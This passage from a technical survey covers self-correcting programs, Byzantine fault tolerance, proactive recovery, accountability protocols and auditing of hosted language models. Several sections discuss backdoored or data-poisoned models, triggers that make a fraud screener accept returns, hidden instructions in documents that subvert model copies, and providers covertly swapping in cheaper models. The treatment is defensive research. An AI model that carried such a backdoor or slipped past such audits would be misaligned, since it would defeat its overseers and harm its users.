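where fixed rules compute the questions u₁ to u_k from x and a random r, and p combines the answers. In the example, the questions are x + r and r, and p subtracts. The questions may depend on one another, but each by itself must be uniformly random whatever x is.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced random self-reducibility in the 1980s to study how hard encryption is to break. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used it to build self-correctors, which take a program that is right on most inputs and produce the right answer on every input with high probability. Richard Lipton developed similar methods. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives his simplest example, in which a program P should return its input x unchanged and is corrected by computing P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r.

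*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to correct a program that multiplies two numbers modulo R. The corrector splits x into random parts x₁ and x₂, splits y the same way, and adds the program's answers for x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. If the program is wrong on at most one pair of inputs in 16, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time. Taking a vote over about 166 rounds, or 664 multiplications, reduces the chance of a wrong final result to one in a million. The corrector only has to generate random numbers, add, subtract and count votes.

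Lipton showed that a polynomial of degree d over a finite field takes d + 1 questions, as long as the field is large enough. The corrector picks a random r and asks for the values at x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. Along this line the polynomial depends on a single variable, so d + 1 values determine it and give its value at x, much as shares determine the secret in Shamir's scheme. For a polynomial of degree 2,

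f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Higher degrees require a more accurate program, because one wrong answer can spoil a round. At degree 99, a round takes 100 questions, so the program must be wrong on fewer than one input in 400 to keep the round's error below a quarter.

Self-correction resembles the error-correcting codes that protect stored data, a connection that *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* traces to early work by Madhu Sudan. The program's answers to every possible question form a table, and an attacker may choose which 1 per cent of them are wrong. The function's structure makes the table redundant, so the corrector can recover any entry from others.

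### What the method requires

The function must have a suitable equation, and someone must know it. Besides multiplication and polynomials, functions with such equations include trigonometric functions and the fast Fourier transform (Noubir and Nussbaumer, 1996). Until recently, experts had to find the equations by hand. Erata and colleagues automated the search and tested it on 80 functions from mathematics and machine learning. A method based on linear regression found equations for 43 of them, and a language model with access to this method found equations for 64.

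One of these functions is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use and for which no such equation was previously known. The ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, so dividing the ratio at x + r by the ratio at r gives the ratio at x, and from that σ(x). But this equation could only help to correct a program that computes the sigmoid inaccurately, not a network that has learned harmful weights.

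The program must also be right on most random inputs. Warmbrand describes a way to check this without a second program, which might share the first one's mistakes. For the function 7x modulo 101, the tester picks random numbers a and b and checks that the program's answers for a and b add up to its answer for a + b. A program that multiplied by 5 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that increasing the input by 1 increases the answer by 7. For modular multiplication, such tests very probably accept a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864 and reject one that is wrong on at least one in 16. A malicious supplier could still build a program that misbehaves only after a certain number of questions, like the time bombs in dishonestly made chips.

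Finally, the attacker must not be able to predict r. If the attacker in the example knows that r will be 50, it can send 71 to make the corrector ask for 71 + 50, which is 20 modulo 101, the one input on which the program is wrong. Repeating the procedure does not help if the attacker can predict every r. The corrector should therefore choose r after the attacker has committed to x. A malicious leader in a protocol like PBFT could aim a question at a bad input if it could choose r. Language models are a poor source of random numbers. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far their output departs from randomness.

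### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study whether self-correction can remove a backdoor that nobody can find. In their example, a tax office buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is right on 90 per cent of returns, but its developer has built in a backdoor and sells tax evaders small changes, such as a different way of writing their address, that make the model accept a fraudulent return. Goldwasser and others had earlier shown how to hide some backdoors so well that detecting them would require breaking standard cryptography. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

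In the 2024 paper, the attacker controls the model and the input, but not the true relationship between inputs and correct answers. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on random examples, but must assume the true relationship has a suitable form. The defence should then give essentially the same answers as a clean model the defender would trust, whatever backdoor the supplied model contains.

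The simplest case is a quantity that depends almost linearly on n numbers. Asking for x + r and r no longer works, because real data have a limited range. If every input lies between 0 and 10 and the attacker chooses 9, adding a random number from the same range usually gives a number above 10, where there is no reason to expect the model to be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a straight line through the attacker's input, so that each point by itself is uniformly random within the allowed range. They extrapolate from the model's answers at these two points to estimate the value at the attacker's input, repeat this several times and take the median.

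This method needs no new training examples, and the number of questions does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. But the two points are usually close together and far from the attacker's input, so small errors in the answers become large ones. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. If a model predicts house prices from 100 numbers, guaranteeing an answer within 20,000 dollars requires the model to be accurate to within 10 dollars on most houses. A refined method reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, but it needs some trustworthy examples and assumes that any noise in the true values is not malicious.

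For polynomials of degree d in n inputs, the error grows by a factor of roughly n^d or more, which is at least a million for 100 inputs and degree 3. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such growth is unavoidable for a closely related task.

They also treat yes-or-no classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. Any such classifier can be written as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each depending on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". If every pattern in the true rule has a large weight, an accurate model must give those patterns large weights too, even if it has a backdoor. The defender queries the model to find the patterns, then estimates their weights afresh from trustworthy examples. This produces a complete clean model, and for some rules it takes much less computation than any known way of learning them from examples alone.

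The accuracy requirement is again severe. Suppose the true rule is a decision tree that asks at most seven questions about 128 inputs. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, the guarantee covers only models that are wrong on at most about one combination in 590,000. A tax model with 90 per cent accuracy is wrong far more often than this, and real tax returns are not uniformly random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real data have a suitable structure.

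A backdoor is easier to reconstruct if the attacker planted its trigger rule only through the labels of training examples (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). The training procedure must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on four language models supported this. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's argument does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

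### Why documents lack this structure

To protect seven copies of a language model that assess a document, the corrector would have to turn the document into several random-looking ones and calculate the correct assessment from the copies' answers. Addition makes this possible for numbers, but no comparable operation is known for documents. Replacing the words with random ones would remove an attacker's hidden instruction but leave gibberish with no correct assessment. Rewriting the document to keep its meaning may also keep the instruction.

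The difficulty lies in the task, so a self-corrector could still help a language model that multiplies numbers. For functions with no structure, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that questioning a suspect model helps little more than collecting the same number of random examples with correct answers. Language has structure, since similar documents often deserve similar assessments, but this similarity is not an exact equation. Programs might be correctable without random self-reducibility. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994) noted in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* that every self-corrector then known used it, but that nobody had settled whether it was necessary.

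Paraphrasing is a rough substitute for randomising a question. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports tests on models with planted backdoors that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89 per cent of the time on average. Paraphrasing the requests reduced this to about 24 per cent on one of two benchmarks. How well paraphrasing works depends on whether the backdoor also responds to words with a similar meaning, and an attacker might deliberately build one that does.

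### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for ordinary text, but only against small changes. It runs a model on many randomly altered versions of an input and combines the answers. Suppose each word in a request has a 90 per cent chance of being hidden, and a safety detector flags 90 per cent of the resulting versions as harmful. If an attacker replaces four words, all four are hidden in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the versions. The change can affect at most the other 34 per cent, so the detector still flags at least 56 per cent, a majority. If the attacker replaces five words, the guaranteed minimum falls to 49 per cent, which is not a majority.

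In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated such guarantees for detectors that read requests with randomly substituted tokens. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered changes to 2.02 tokens on average. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covered 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix added to the request. Methods with provable guarantees are also often too resource-intensive to use in practice, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

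Smoothing queries the model on inputs close to the attacker's, whereas a self-corrector queries it on inputs drawn from the whole range. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a malicious developer can defeat smoothing by making the model wrong on everything near a chosen input, which hardly affects its average accuracy. Smoothing also assumes that the attacker slightly changes an input the model handles correctly, but an attacker who writes the whole document isn't limited to that.

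## Restoring replicas before too many are compromised

A limit of f faulty replicas is hard to maintain over the life of a service. Suppose an attacker breaks into one replica a month and stays hidden in each. A service with four replicas, which tolerates one fault, loses its guarantee in the second month. A service with seven replicas loses it in the third month, and one with a hundred, which tolerates 33 faults, in the thirty-fourth. Diverse software also only delays this loss. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues point out in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* that it makes the attacker develop f + 1 separate attacks, but a long-lived system gives the attacker years to do so.

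The alternative is to keep restoring replicas to a clean state, so that the attacker loses control of some while compromising others. Operators can't wait for signs of a break-in, because a compromised replica may behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of them to defeat the system. Castro and Liskov therefore restore every replica on a schedule, including those nobody suspects, an approach called proactive recovery.

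### An attacker who moves from machine to machine

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the mobile adversary, a model of an attacker that moves between machines. The attacker has a fixed number of pebbles and can place them on any machines at the start of each round. A pebble gives the attacker complete control of a machine, including everything in its memory. When the attacker moves the pebble elsewhere, the machine restarts with a fresh copy of its program from read-only memory. Over time the attacker may control every machine, but never more at once than there are pebbles. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that a network can still keep a database correct and secret as long as the pebbles cover no more than a certain constant fraction of the machines.

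A restarted machine needs new random numbers, because the attacker has seen its memory and could otherwise predict its choices. Machines must also be able to erase old data, or the attacker could gradually collect enough of it to reconstruct the secrets. Ostrovsky and Yung assumed that defenders detect infections as fast as they spread. Scheduled recovery doesn't need detection, but it has to restore machines faster than the attacker compromises them.

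### How a replica recovers

Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, added scheduled recovery to PBFT. Each machine needs three protected pieces of hardware:

- A watchdog timer interrupts the machine at regular intervals and starts the recovery program.
- Read-only memory holds the recovery program and the other replicas' public keys.
- A cryptographic coprocessor, a separate chip, signs messages with the replica's private key without revealing it. It numbers its signatures with a counter that never goes backwards.

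Castro and Liskov assume that an attacker without physical access to the machine cannot tamper with any of these. Recovery then takes six steps.

1. The timer goes off. If the replica is the leader, it tells the others to move on to the next leader, so that they don't have to wait for their own timers to expire.
2. The recovery program saves the replica's log and data to disk and reboots the machine from write-protected code. This removes any program the attacker left behind.
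3. The replica sends out new session keys, which the other replicas must use to authenticate their messages to it. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied the old keys could impersonate them and disrupt the recovery.
4. The replica asks the others how many requests they have processed. From their answers it calculates a sequence number above which it will send no messages until it has a verified state. This limits the harm that false entries in its saved log can do.
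5. The replica sends a recovery request, which goes through the same three phases as a client's request. When the other replicas execute it, they issue new session keys too, so the attacker can't keep forging messages with the old ones.
6. The replica checks its data against digests from the other replicas. The data form a tree whose smallest parts are pages of 4 kilobytes, so the replica can locate the wrong or outdated pages and fetch only those.

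Most recovering replicas are healthy, and recovery must not make them faulty. If a healthy replica lost its data when it rebooted, the recovery itself could push the number of faulty replicas above f. Each replica therefore keeps its saved state, even though that state may be corrupt, and uses it to process requests during the later steps of recovery.

### The window of vulnerability

Old messages can be dangerous even after the replicas that sent them have recovered. With four replicas, a certificate consists of three matching messages, at most one of which may come from a faulty replica. If a replica could collect them over several months, two might come from replicas that the attacker controlled at different times. Replicas therefore change their session keys often, and at each change they discard messages that aren't yet part of a complete certificate.

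The window of vulnerability is the period within which no more than f replicas may become faulty. Castro and Liskov give its length as

T_v = 2T_k + T_r,

where T_k is the longest time between key changes and T_r is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery. The formula includes 2T_k because the messages in one certificate may come from a period of that length.

An attacker may take over a replica just after it recovers, so T_r is normally the time between two recoveries of the same replica. At most f replicas recover at once, to avoid interrupting the service. A system of 3f + 1 replicas therefore needs four rounds to recover them all, so the time between a replica's recoveries must be at least four times as long as one recovery takes.

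Castro and Liskov measured recovery in a file service with four replicas that changed keys every 15 seconds.

| Size of file system and reboot time | Longest recovery | Interval between a replica's recoveries | Window | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 megabytes, 30 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 1 gigabyte, 30 seconds | 144 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2% |
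| 205 megabytes, 1 second | 13 seconds | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 27% |

The extra running time is measured against the same service without recoveries. Rebooting took most of the recovery time with the smaller file system and the slower reboot, while checking data took most of it with the larger file system. The prototype simulated the protected hardware in software and replaced each reboot with a pause. The windows would be longer if an attacker had corrupted the replicas' data.

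With recovery, the service can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than f replicas fail within any one window. Suppose the attacker's break-ins come at random times, on average once a month, and the window is 4 minutes. The chance that a break-in is followed by another within 4 minutes is about 1 in 11,000, so a service with four replicas would last about 900 years on average. But an attacker who has found ways into two replicas can choose to use both in the same minute.

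### Extra replicas to cover for absent ones

A replica can't answer while it reboots. If one of four replicas is malicious and a healthy one is rebooting, only two healthy replicas remain. A quorum needs three, so the malicious replica can stop the service by refusing to take part. In Castro and Liskov's design, the attacker can delay decisions this way but can't cause conflicting ones, because a rebooting replica keeps its log and sends no false messages, so any two quorums still share an honest member. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) says that a system with f servers offline for refreshing can offer no security guarantees at all, which is too strong a claim for this design.

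To avoid the delay, a system needs more replicas. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, gives the minimum as 3f + 2k + 1, where k is the number of replicas that may recover at the same time. As with the ordinary bound, the minimum depends on how many members two quorums share. Up to f malicious and k recovering replicas may be silent, so a quorum can have no more than n − f − k members, and two quorums of that size may share as few as n − 2f − 2k. They must share at least f + 1 to guarantee that one is honest, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1. With one fault and one recovery at a time, the system needs six replicas and quorums of four.

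In Sousa's simulations, systems with only 3f + 1 replicas had long outages, especially when recoveries were slow or the attacker was nearly as strong as the designers had assumed. Platania and colleagues calculate that when a leader recovers in a system that stores a lot of data, the worst delay can last hours with 3f + 1 replicas but less than a second with 3f + 2k + 1. *n-m-Variant Systems* also relies on extra machines, and keeps m active replicas of each of n different versions of the software.

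Some attackers reveal themselves before the next scheduled recovery, for example by flooding the network with messages. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues let replicas force such a peer to recover early. At least f + 1 replicas must accuse it, so at least one accuser is honest. If f + 1 replicas are certain of the fault, the recovery starts immediately. If some of them only suspect it, perhaps because the accused is slow, the recovery waits for a reserved slot, so that mistaken suspicions don't take too many healthy replicas offline. These slots lengthen the time between a replica's scheduled recoveries, doubling it when f = k = 1, which helps an attacker who stays hidden.

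### Renewing the shares of a secret

Rebooting a machine can't take back data that an attacker has already copied. If several servers hold shares of a secret key, an attacker who breaks into one server a month can eventually collect enough shares to reconstruct the key, even if each server is clean again before the next break-in. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes an efficient way for the servers to replace their shares without changing or reassembling the secret. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues) credits Ostrovsky and Yung with the first scheme of this kind.

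In the earlier example, three servers share the secret 5 using the line 5 + 3x modulo 11, and any two can recover it. Their shares are 8, 0 and 3. To renew them, the servers add the values of a random line that is 0 at x = 0. If that line is 4x, its values are 4, 8 and 1, and the new shares are 1, 8 and 4. These lie on the line 5 + 7x, which still has 5 as its secret. A thief with server 1's old share and server 2's new one has two 8s, and the flat line through them gives 8 as the secret instead of 5. The two shares are equally consistent with every possible secret, because the slope changed at random between the thefts.

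The servers choose the random line together. Each picks its own line through zero and gives every server, including itself, the value at that server's position. Each server then adds the values it receives to its share. If the three servers pick x, 5x and 9x, the sum is 15x, which is 4x modulo 11. A malicious server might pick a line that doesn't pass through zero, which would change the secret, so the full scheme lets the others check its contribution.

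The servers must then erase their old shares. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. With weekly renewal, an attacker has one week, instead of five years, to steal enough shares. The scheme requires that the attacker control fewer than half the servers in each period, and a server that is corrupt during a renewal counts as corrupt in both the period before and the period after. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues extended proactive secret sharing to a dishonest majority in *Brief Announcement* (2016).

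In Sousa's prototype, six machines on a network with guaranteed timing renewed their shares in less than 30 milliseconds. They could do this every two seconds with an overhead below 2 per cent.

### Delaying the recovery

Recovery and renewal protect a system only if they happen on time. Sousa showed that on an asynchronous network no design can guarantee that the number of faulty machines stays within f.

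One of his examples is CODEX, a service for storing secrets, whose servers hold shares of its private key and renew them regularly. The attacker breaks into f + 1 servers, one after another, but only slows down their clocks. The attacker also blocks messages from the other servers that would trigger a renewal, and so can postpone the next one for as long as necessary. The attacker then returns to the same f + 1 servers and copies their shares. CODEX renews its shares with the protocol from *APSS*, which Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse designed for asynchronous systems. The protocol tolerates some attacks that slow down machines or messages, but it can't protect the key if it starts too late.

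Castro and Liskov's watchdog timer prevents this attack, because the attacker can't slow the timer down. Sousa objects that the timer guarantees only that recovery starts. To finish recovering, the replica has to exchange messages over the ordinary network, and an attacker who delays them could make the window last as long as the system does.

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that they can't limit the window during such an attack. They suggest that replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. The administrator could then stop the replicas from accepting requests and complete the recovery over a private network. This interrupts the service, but an attacker who can block recovery can also block requests. Sousa replies that an attacker who tampers with the clocks might also prevent the alert.

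Sousa's solution runs the recovery program in a separate, trusted part of each machine with guaranteed timing, so it can reload the code on schedule whatever happens on the main network. The replica still needs that network to fetch clean data, so an attacker can delay its return to service. The design also depends on the attacker never reaching the trusted part. Sousa does not address attackers who break into machines faster than the designers assumed, a problem he considers unsolvable.

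### Changing the code at each restart

A replica that restarts with the same code has the same flaws. An attacker may need months to find a flaw but only seconds to exploit it again. If the replicas are identical, the attacker can break into more than f of them within one window, and can break into each one again as soon as it recovers. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend diverse replicas. They expect recovery without diversity to help against gradual problems such as memory leaks, and against attacks that take longer than the window.

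*Proactive Obfuscation* (Roeder and Schneider, 2010) proposed changing the code at every restart. The method automatically generates versions of a program that do the same job with different machine code. Roeder and Schneider used it in a firewall and a storage service. An attack that depends on the details of one version may fail on the next, so it is harder for an attacker to prepare several attacks in advance and launch them together.

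Each time a replica recovers, Platania and colleagues compile a new version of its program. Their compiler uses a new random number to insert instructions that do nothing, replace others with equivalents and rearrange how the program uses memory. They calculate that a system can last 30 years with 95 per cent confidence, even if each recovering replica has to fetch a terabyte of data. But this figure depends on an assumption about how well a single replica resists attack, which is hard to know in advance.

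Platania and colleagues warn that neither recovery nor diversity has any effect on attacks that exploit a flaw in the protocol. Their example is SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in an ordinary input. Every new version of a vulnerable program would carry out the command, because changing the machine code doesn't change what the program does with its input.

Proactive recovery stops compromised replicas from accumulating, but it doesn't protect against a single input that defeats all of them within one window. It may even preserve the damage, because a recovering replica treats the data that a quorum agreed on as correct. If all the others have carried out a harmful request, it will copy the result. Similarly, resetting seven copies of a language model would remove anything a malicious document had left in their working memory, but the same document could subvert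 them again because they would restart with the same weights.

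## Detecting and proving misbehaviour instead of hiding it

If one of the four replicas in a PBFT service sends a false reply, the client still gets the right answer and may never learn about the fault. Engineers call this masking. The alternative, detection, is to let the fault happen, find out afterwards which machine caused it, and repair or exclude that machine. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) describes masking and detection as largely complementary. A system is accountable if it can also prove to third parties which component broke the protocol.

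Masking one Byzantine fault usually takes four replicas, because the correct ones have to reach the right result despite the faulty one, but a single correct machine can prove that another misbehaved if it has the right evidence.

### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a general way to make a distributed system accountable. The machines, called nodes, must run deterministic programs and be able to sign messages, but they can all do different jobs.

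Suppose node B has 10 units of storage to lend. Node A asks for 5, node C asks for 8, and B grants both requests. Each reply looks reasonable by itself, so only someone who sees both can tell that B has promised 13 units. PeerReview catches B as follows.

1. Every node logs the messages it sends and receives. Each log entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would therefore change every later hash.
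2. When B replies to A, it attaches a signed statement of its latest hash, which commits it to everything in its log so far. A's acknowledgement includes a similar statement about A's log, so neither can later deny the exchange.
3. A and C forward B's signed statements to B's witnesses, a few other nodes that have the job of checking B.
4. The witnesses ask B for the log entries that connect these statements. If B kept one log for A and another for C, no single chain of hashes fits both statements, and B's own signatures prove that it tampered with its log.
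5. If B kept a single log, each witness starts a reference copy of B's program from a saved state and feeds it the logged inputs. The reference copy holds back the second request until enough storage is free, but B's log contains two grants. The signed log proves that B broke the protocol.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it themselves, so they don't have to trust the witnesses.

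It is harder to prove that a silent node is misbehaving, because its reply may only be late. PeerReview therefore distinguishes exposed nodes, against which there is proof, from suspected ones. If a node doesn't answer a message, its witnesses send it the message again as a challenge and suspect it until it responds. Other nodes can refuse to deal with it in the meantime.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees for PeerReview. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, the correct nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect either that node or a faulty accomplice. They never expose a correct node or suspect one forever. The first guarantee requires that each node or at least one of its witnesses be correct. If at most f nodes are faulty, f witnesses per node are enough, because a faulty node can have at most f − 1 faulty witnesses. With too few witnesses,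 PeerReview may miss faults, but it still doesn't expose correct nodes.

In one experiment, three faulty nodes in an email system held all three full copies of a stored item and claimed that it did not exist. A vote among the three would have produced the same false answer. With PeerReview, the other nodes exposed the faulty ones after their first false reply, and the system restored the item from an archive.

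The measured overhead was considerable. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request, which matters on a fast local network but hardly at all over the internet. When each file server had two witnesses, it handled about a third as many requests as before, because it also had to replay the requests of two other servers. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone the replays and run at almost full speed. In the email system, five witnesses per node raised traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

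Large systems can save work by accepting a small risk of missing a fault. If a tenth of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing detection takes 100 witnesses per node. With nine randomly chosen witnesses per node, the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million, according to Haeberlen and colleagues' formula.

### Which faults leave evidence

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov divide all possible faults into four classes, according to what the correct nodes could learn by pooling their evidence.

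| Class | What the correct nodes can establish | Can they detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Nothing, because a system without faults could have sent them the same messages | No |
| Ambiguous | Some node is faulty, but perhaps not one of the suspects | No, unless they widen the list of suspects |
| Omission | One of the suspects failed to send or acknowledge a required message | Yes, but only as a suspicion |
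| Commission | One of the suspects sent messages that a correct node would never send | Yes, with proof |

If a weather station reports a gale during a light breeze and nobody else measures the wind, the fault is non-observable. Other faults are ambiguous. Suppose two nodes must each send node D a number from 1 to 10, and D must report the sum to node K. If K receives 23, at least one of the other three nodes is faulty, but the report alone doesn't show whether D added wrongly or received a number that was too high.

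An omission has no self-contained proof on a network without deadlines, and detecting one takes more messages than detecting a fault of commission. In the worst case, for every message of the original system, correct nodes must send f + 2 messages to detect faults of commission and 3f + 4 to detect omissions (3 and 7 when f = 1). If all correct nodes must also agree on whom to suspect of an omission, and half or more of the nodes may be faulty, detecting omissions takes (N − 1)² messages for N nodes, or 81 in a system of ten.

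### Proving who broke a blockchain

Replaying logs is unnecessary if the protocol's rules are so simple that two signed messages can prove a violation. Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, designed such rules for Ethereum. A vote in Casper links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. Each checkpoint has a height, which is its position in the sequence of checkpoints. A validator must never do either of the following:

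- sign two different votes whose targets have the same height
- sign one vote that surrounds another, meaning that its source is lower and its target is higher than those of the other vote

Buterin and Griffith use the term accountable safety for Ethereum's guarantee that two conflicting checkpoints can't be finalised unless validators with at least a third of the stake break the rules. The two-thirds majorities needed to finalise both checkpoints must overlap by at least a third of the stake, and the validators in that overlap can't avoid breaking one of the protocol's two voting rules.

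Suppose validators have finalised checkpoint A at height 5, which requires two thirds of the stake to vote for a link from A to a checkpoint at height 6. Suppose they have also finalised B, at height 8 on a different branch. A chain of links must lead up to B, each with votes from two thirds of the stake. If this chain includes a checkpoint at height 5 or 6, that checkpoint differs from the one at the same height on A's branch. Two thirds of the stake voted for each, so at least a third signed votes for two targets at the same height. If the chain skips both heights, one of its links must jump over them, for example from 4 to 7. That link surrounds the one from 5 to 6, so at least a third of the stake signed one vote that surrounds another. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), other researchers have checked the theorem with the proof-checking program Coq.

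In the original design, a validator that breaks a rule loses its whole deposit, and whoever submits the two votes as evidence gets a small part of it. Ethereum calls this penalty slashing. It works only while the validator has a deposit to lose. Validators that once held two thirds of the stake could withdraw their money, then use their old keys to finalise a different history without losing anything. Buterin and Griffith therefore delay withdrawals until about four months after a validator leaves. They also require that users' software never reverse a finalised block, and expect users to come online every month or two to learn which blocks are final.

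Other protocols vary widely in how much they can prove. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, studied cases where more than f of 3f + 1 replicas are malicious and cause two honest replicas to decide differently. If PBFT's replicas sign all their messages and at most 2f replicas are malicious, the records of a single honest replica can prove the guilt of f + 1 culprits. With four replicas, two of them malicious, this identifies both. If the replicas sometimes use message authentication codes instead of signatures, as in the faster version of PBFT, even the records of all honest replicas can't prove anyone guilty, because the receiver of a code has the same key as the sender and could have made the code itself.

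These two versions of PBFT tolerate the same number of faults, so designers who compare only fault tolerance could overlook the difference. Using fewer replicas can also leave less evidence of misbehaviour. Sheng and colleagues proved that a protocol with 2f + 1 replicas on a synchronous network cannot guarantee proof against more than one culprit.

### When proof comes too late

Designers can add accountability even to systems that cannot mask any malicious faults. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) does this for Raft and Paxos, two widely used protocols that tolerate only crashes. A single malicious replica can still make honest ones disagree, but an audit can then prove which replica was responsible. Operators who expect malice to be rare may prefer this to running extra replicas, especially if the threat of exposure deters misbehaviour.

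However, Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has serious and irreversible effects, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine. Accountability also requires lasting identities, because a culprit who can rejoin under a new name has little to fear. And if an attacker has broken into someone else's machine, the penalty falls on the machine's owner.

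Penalties can also threaten people who acted in good faith, as happened on the Holesky test network. Most of its validators had voted for an invalid chain because of a wrong setting in their software. Those votes broke neither of Casper's rules, which only compare a validator's votes with one another, but moving to the valid chain could break one. Suppose a validator had voted for a link from height 11 to 12 on the invalid chain. The last justified checkpoint on the valid chain was older, say at height 10, so a later vote there might link 10 to 50 and surround the earlier vote. ChainSafe found that all the validators it had run since the network's launch risked being slashed in this way if they switched to the valid chain.

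Validators' software normally has slashing protection, which blocks any vote that would break a rule. On Holesky, this protection kept validators from helping the valid chain. On 27 February 2025 EthStaker, a community of Ethereum validators, told operators not to remove it, but the next day told them to do so. The developers' *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* describe a plan to get validators slashed in batches, starting with the developers' own. The developers expected this to take several weeks because only eight validators could leave per epoch. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports one participant's objection that people with real money at stake would never accept having most of it slashed.

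### Checking a language model by running it again

Companies that sell access to language models could save money by secretly running a cheaper model, and an intruder could alter a model's answers. An auditor with a copy of the model might catch both by running the same request again, as a PeerReview witness would. But language models often give different outputs for the same input, even with the same random seed.

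The differences come from rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit number format. Adding the first two numbers first gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. The order of additions depends on the graphics processor and on how many other requests the server is handling. One multiplication gave 0 on one NVIDIA processor and 0.0020 on another. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different outputs, although the model was set to pick the most likely token every time.

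One solution is to make every run identical. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the customer's request fixes the type of processor, the software versions and the random seed. The operator runs the model this way, signs a receipt for each answer and puts down a deposit. Anyone can challenge an answer within a set period, and a committee then runs the request again. The operator loses its deposit unless two thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes. Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind the system, emphasise that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud. But penalising the operator depends on the committee, so they also assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake.

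Making runs identical slows them down, because a fixed order of additions prevents some of the parallel work that makes graphics processors fast. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this slowdown by generating text in the ordinary way and then checking the tokens in a separate pass with a fixed order. Badash and colleagues leave the original run unchanged. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA processors round and add, and reproduced those processors' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor only needs to know which type of processor did the original work.

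Karvonen and colleagues instead accept small differences and measure them. A model gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can calculate each winning token and how far the provider's token fell short of it. Honest providers matched the auditor on more than 98 per cent of tokens. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a cheaper version with 4-bit weights. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the standard test missed some when honest providers used different types of processor.

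Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes within the small differences that a check tolerates. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each type of operation in the network. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, a coordinator checks it, and the loser pays a penalty.

Spot checks work best against a provider that cheats often. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing system, assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10 per cent of requests. At that rate, 44 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of catching it, if every check is conclusive. To have the same chance of catching an intruder who alters one answer in 10,000, the auditor would need about 46,000 checks. Karvonen and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it when the developer keeps them secret.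 *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other auditing methods need similar access.

### Replaying a faulty program

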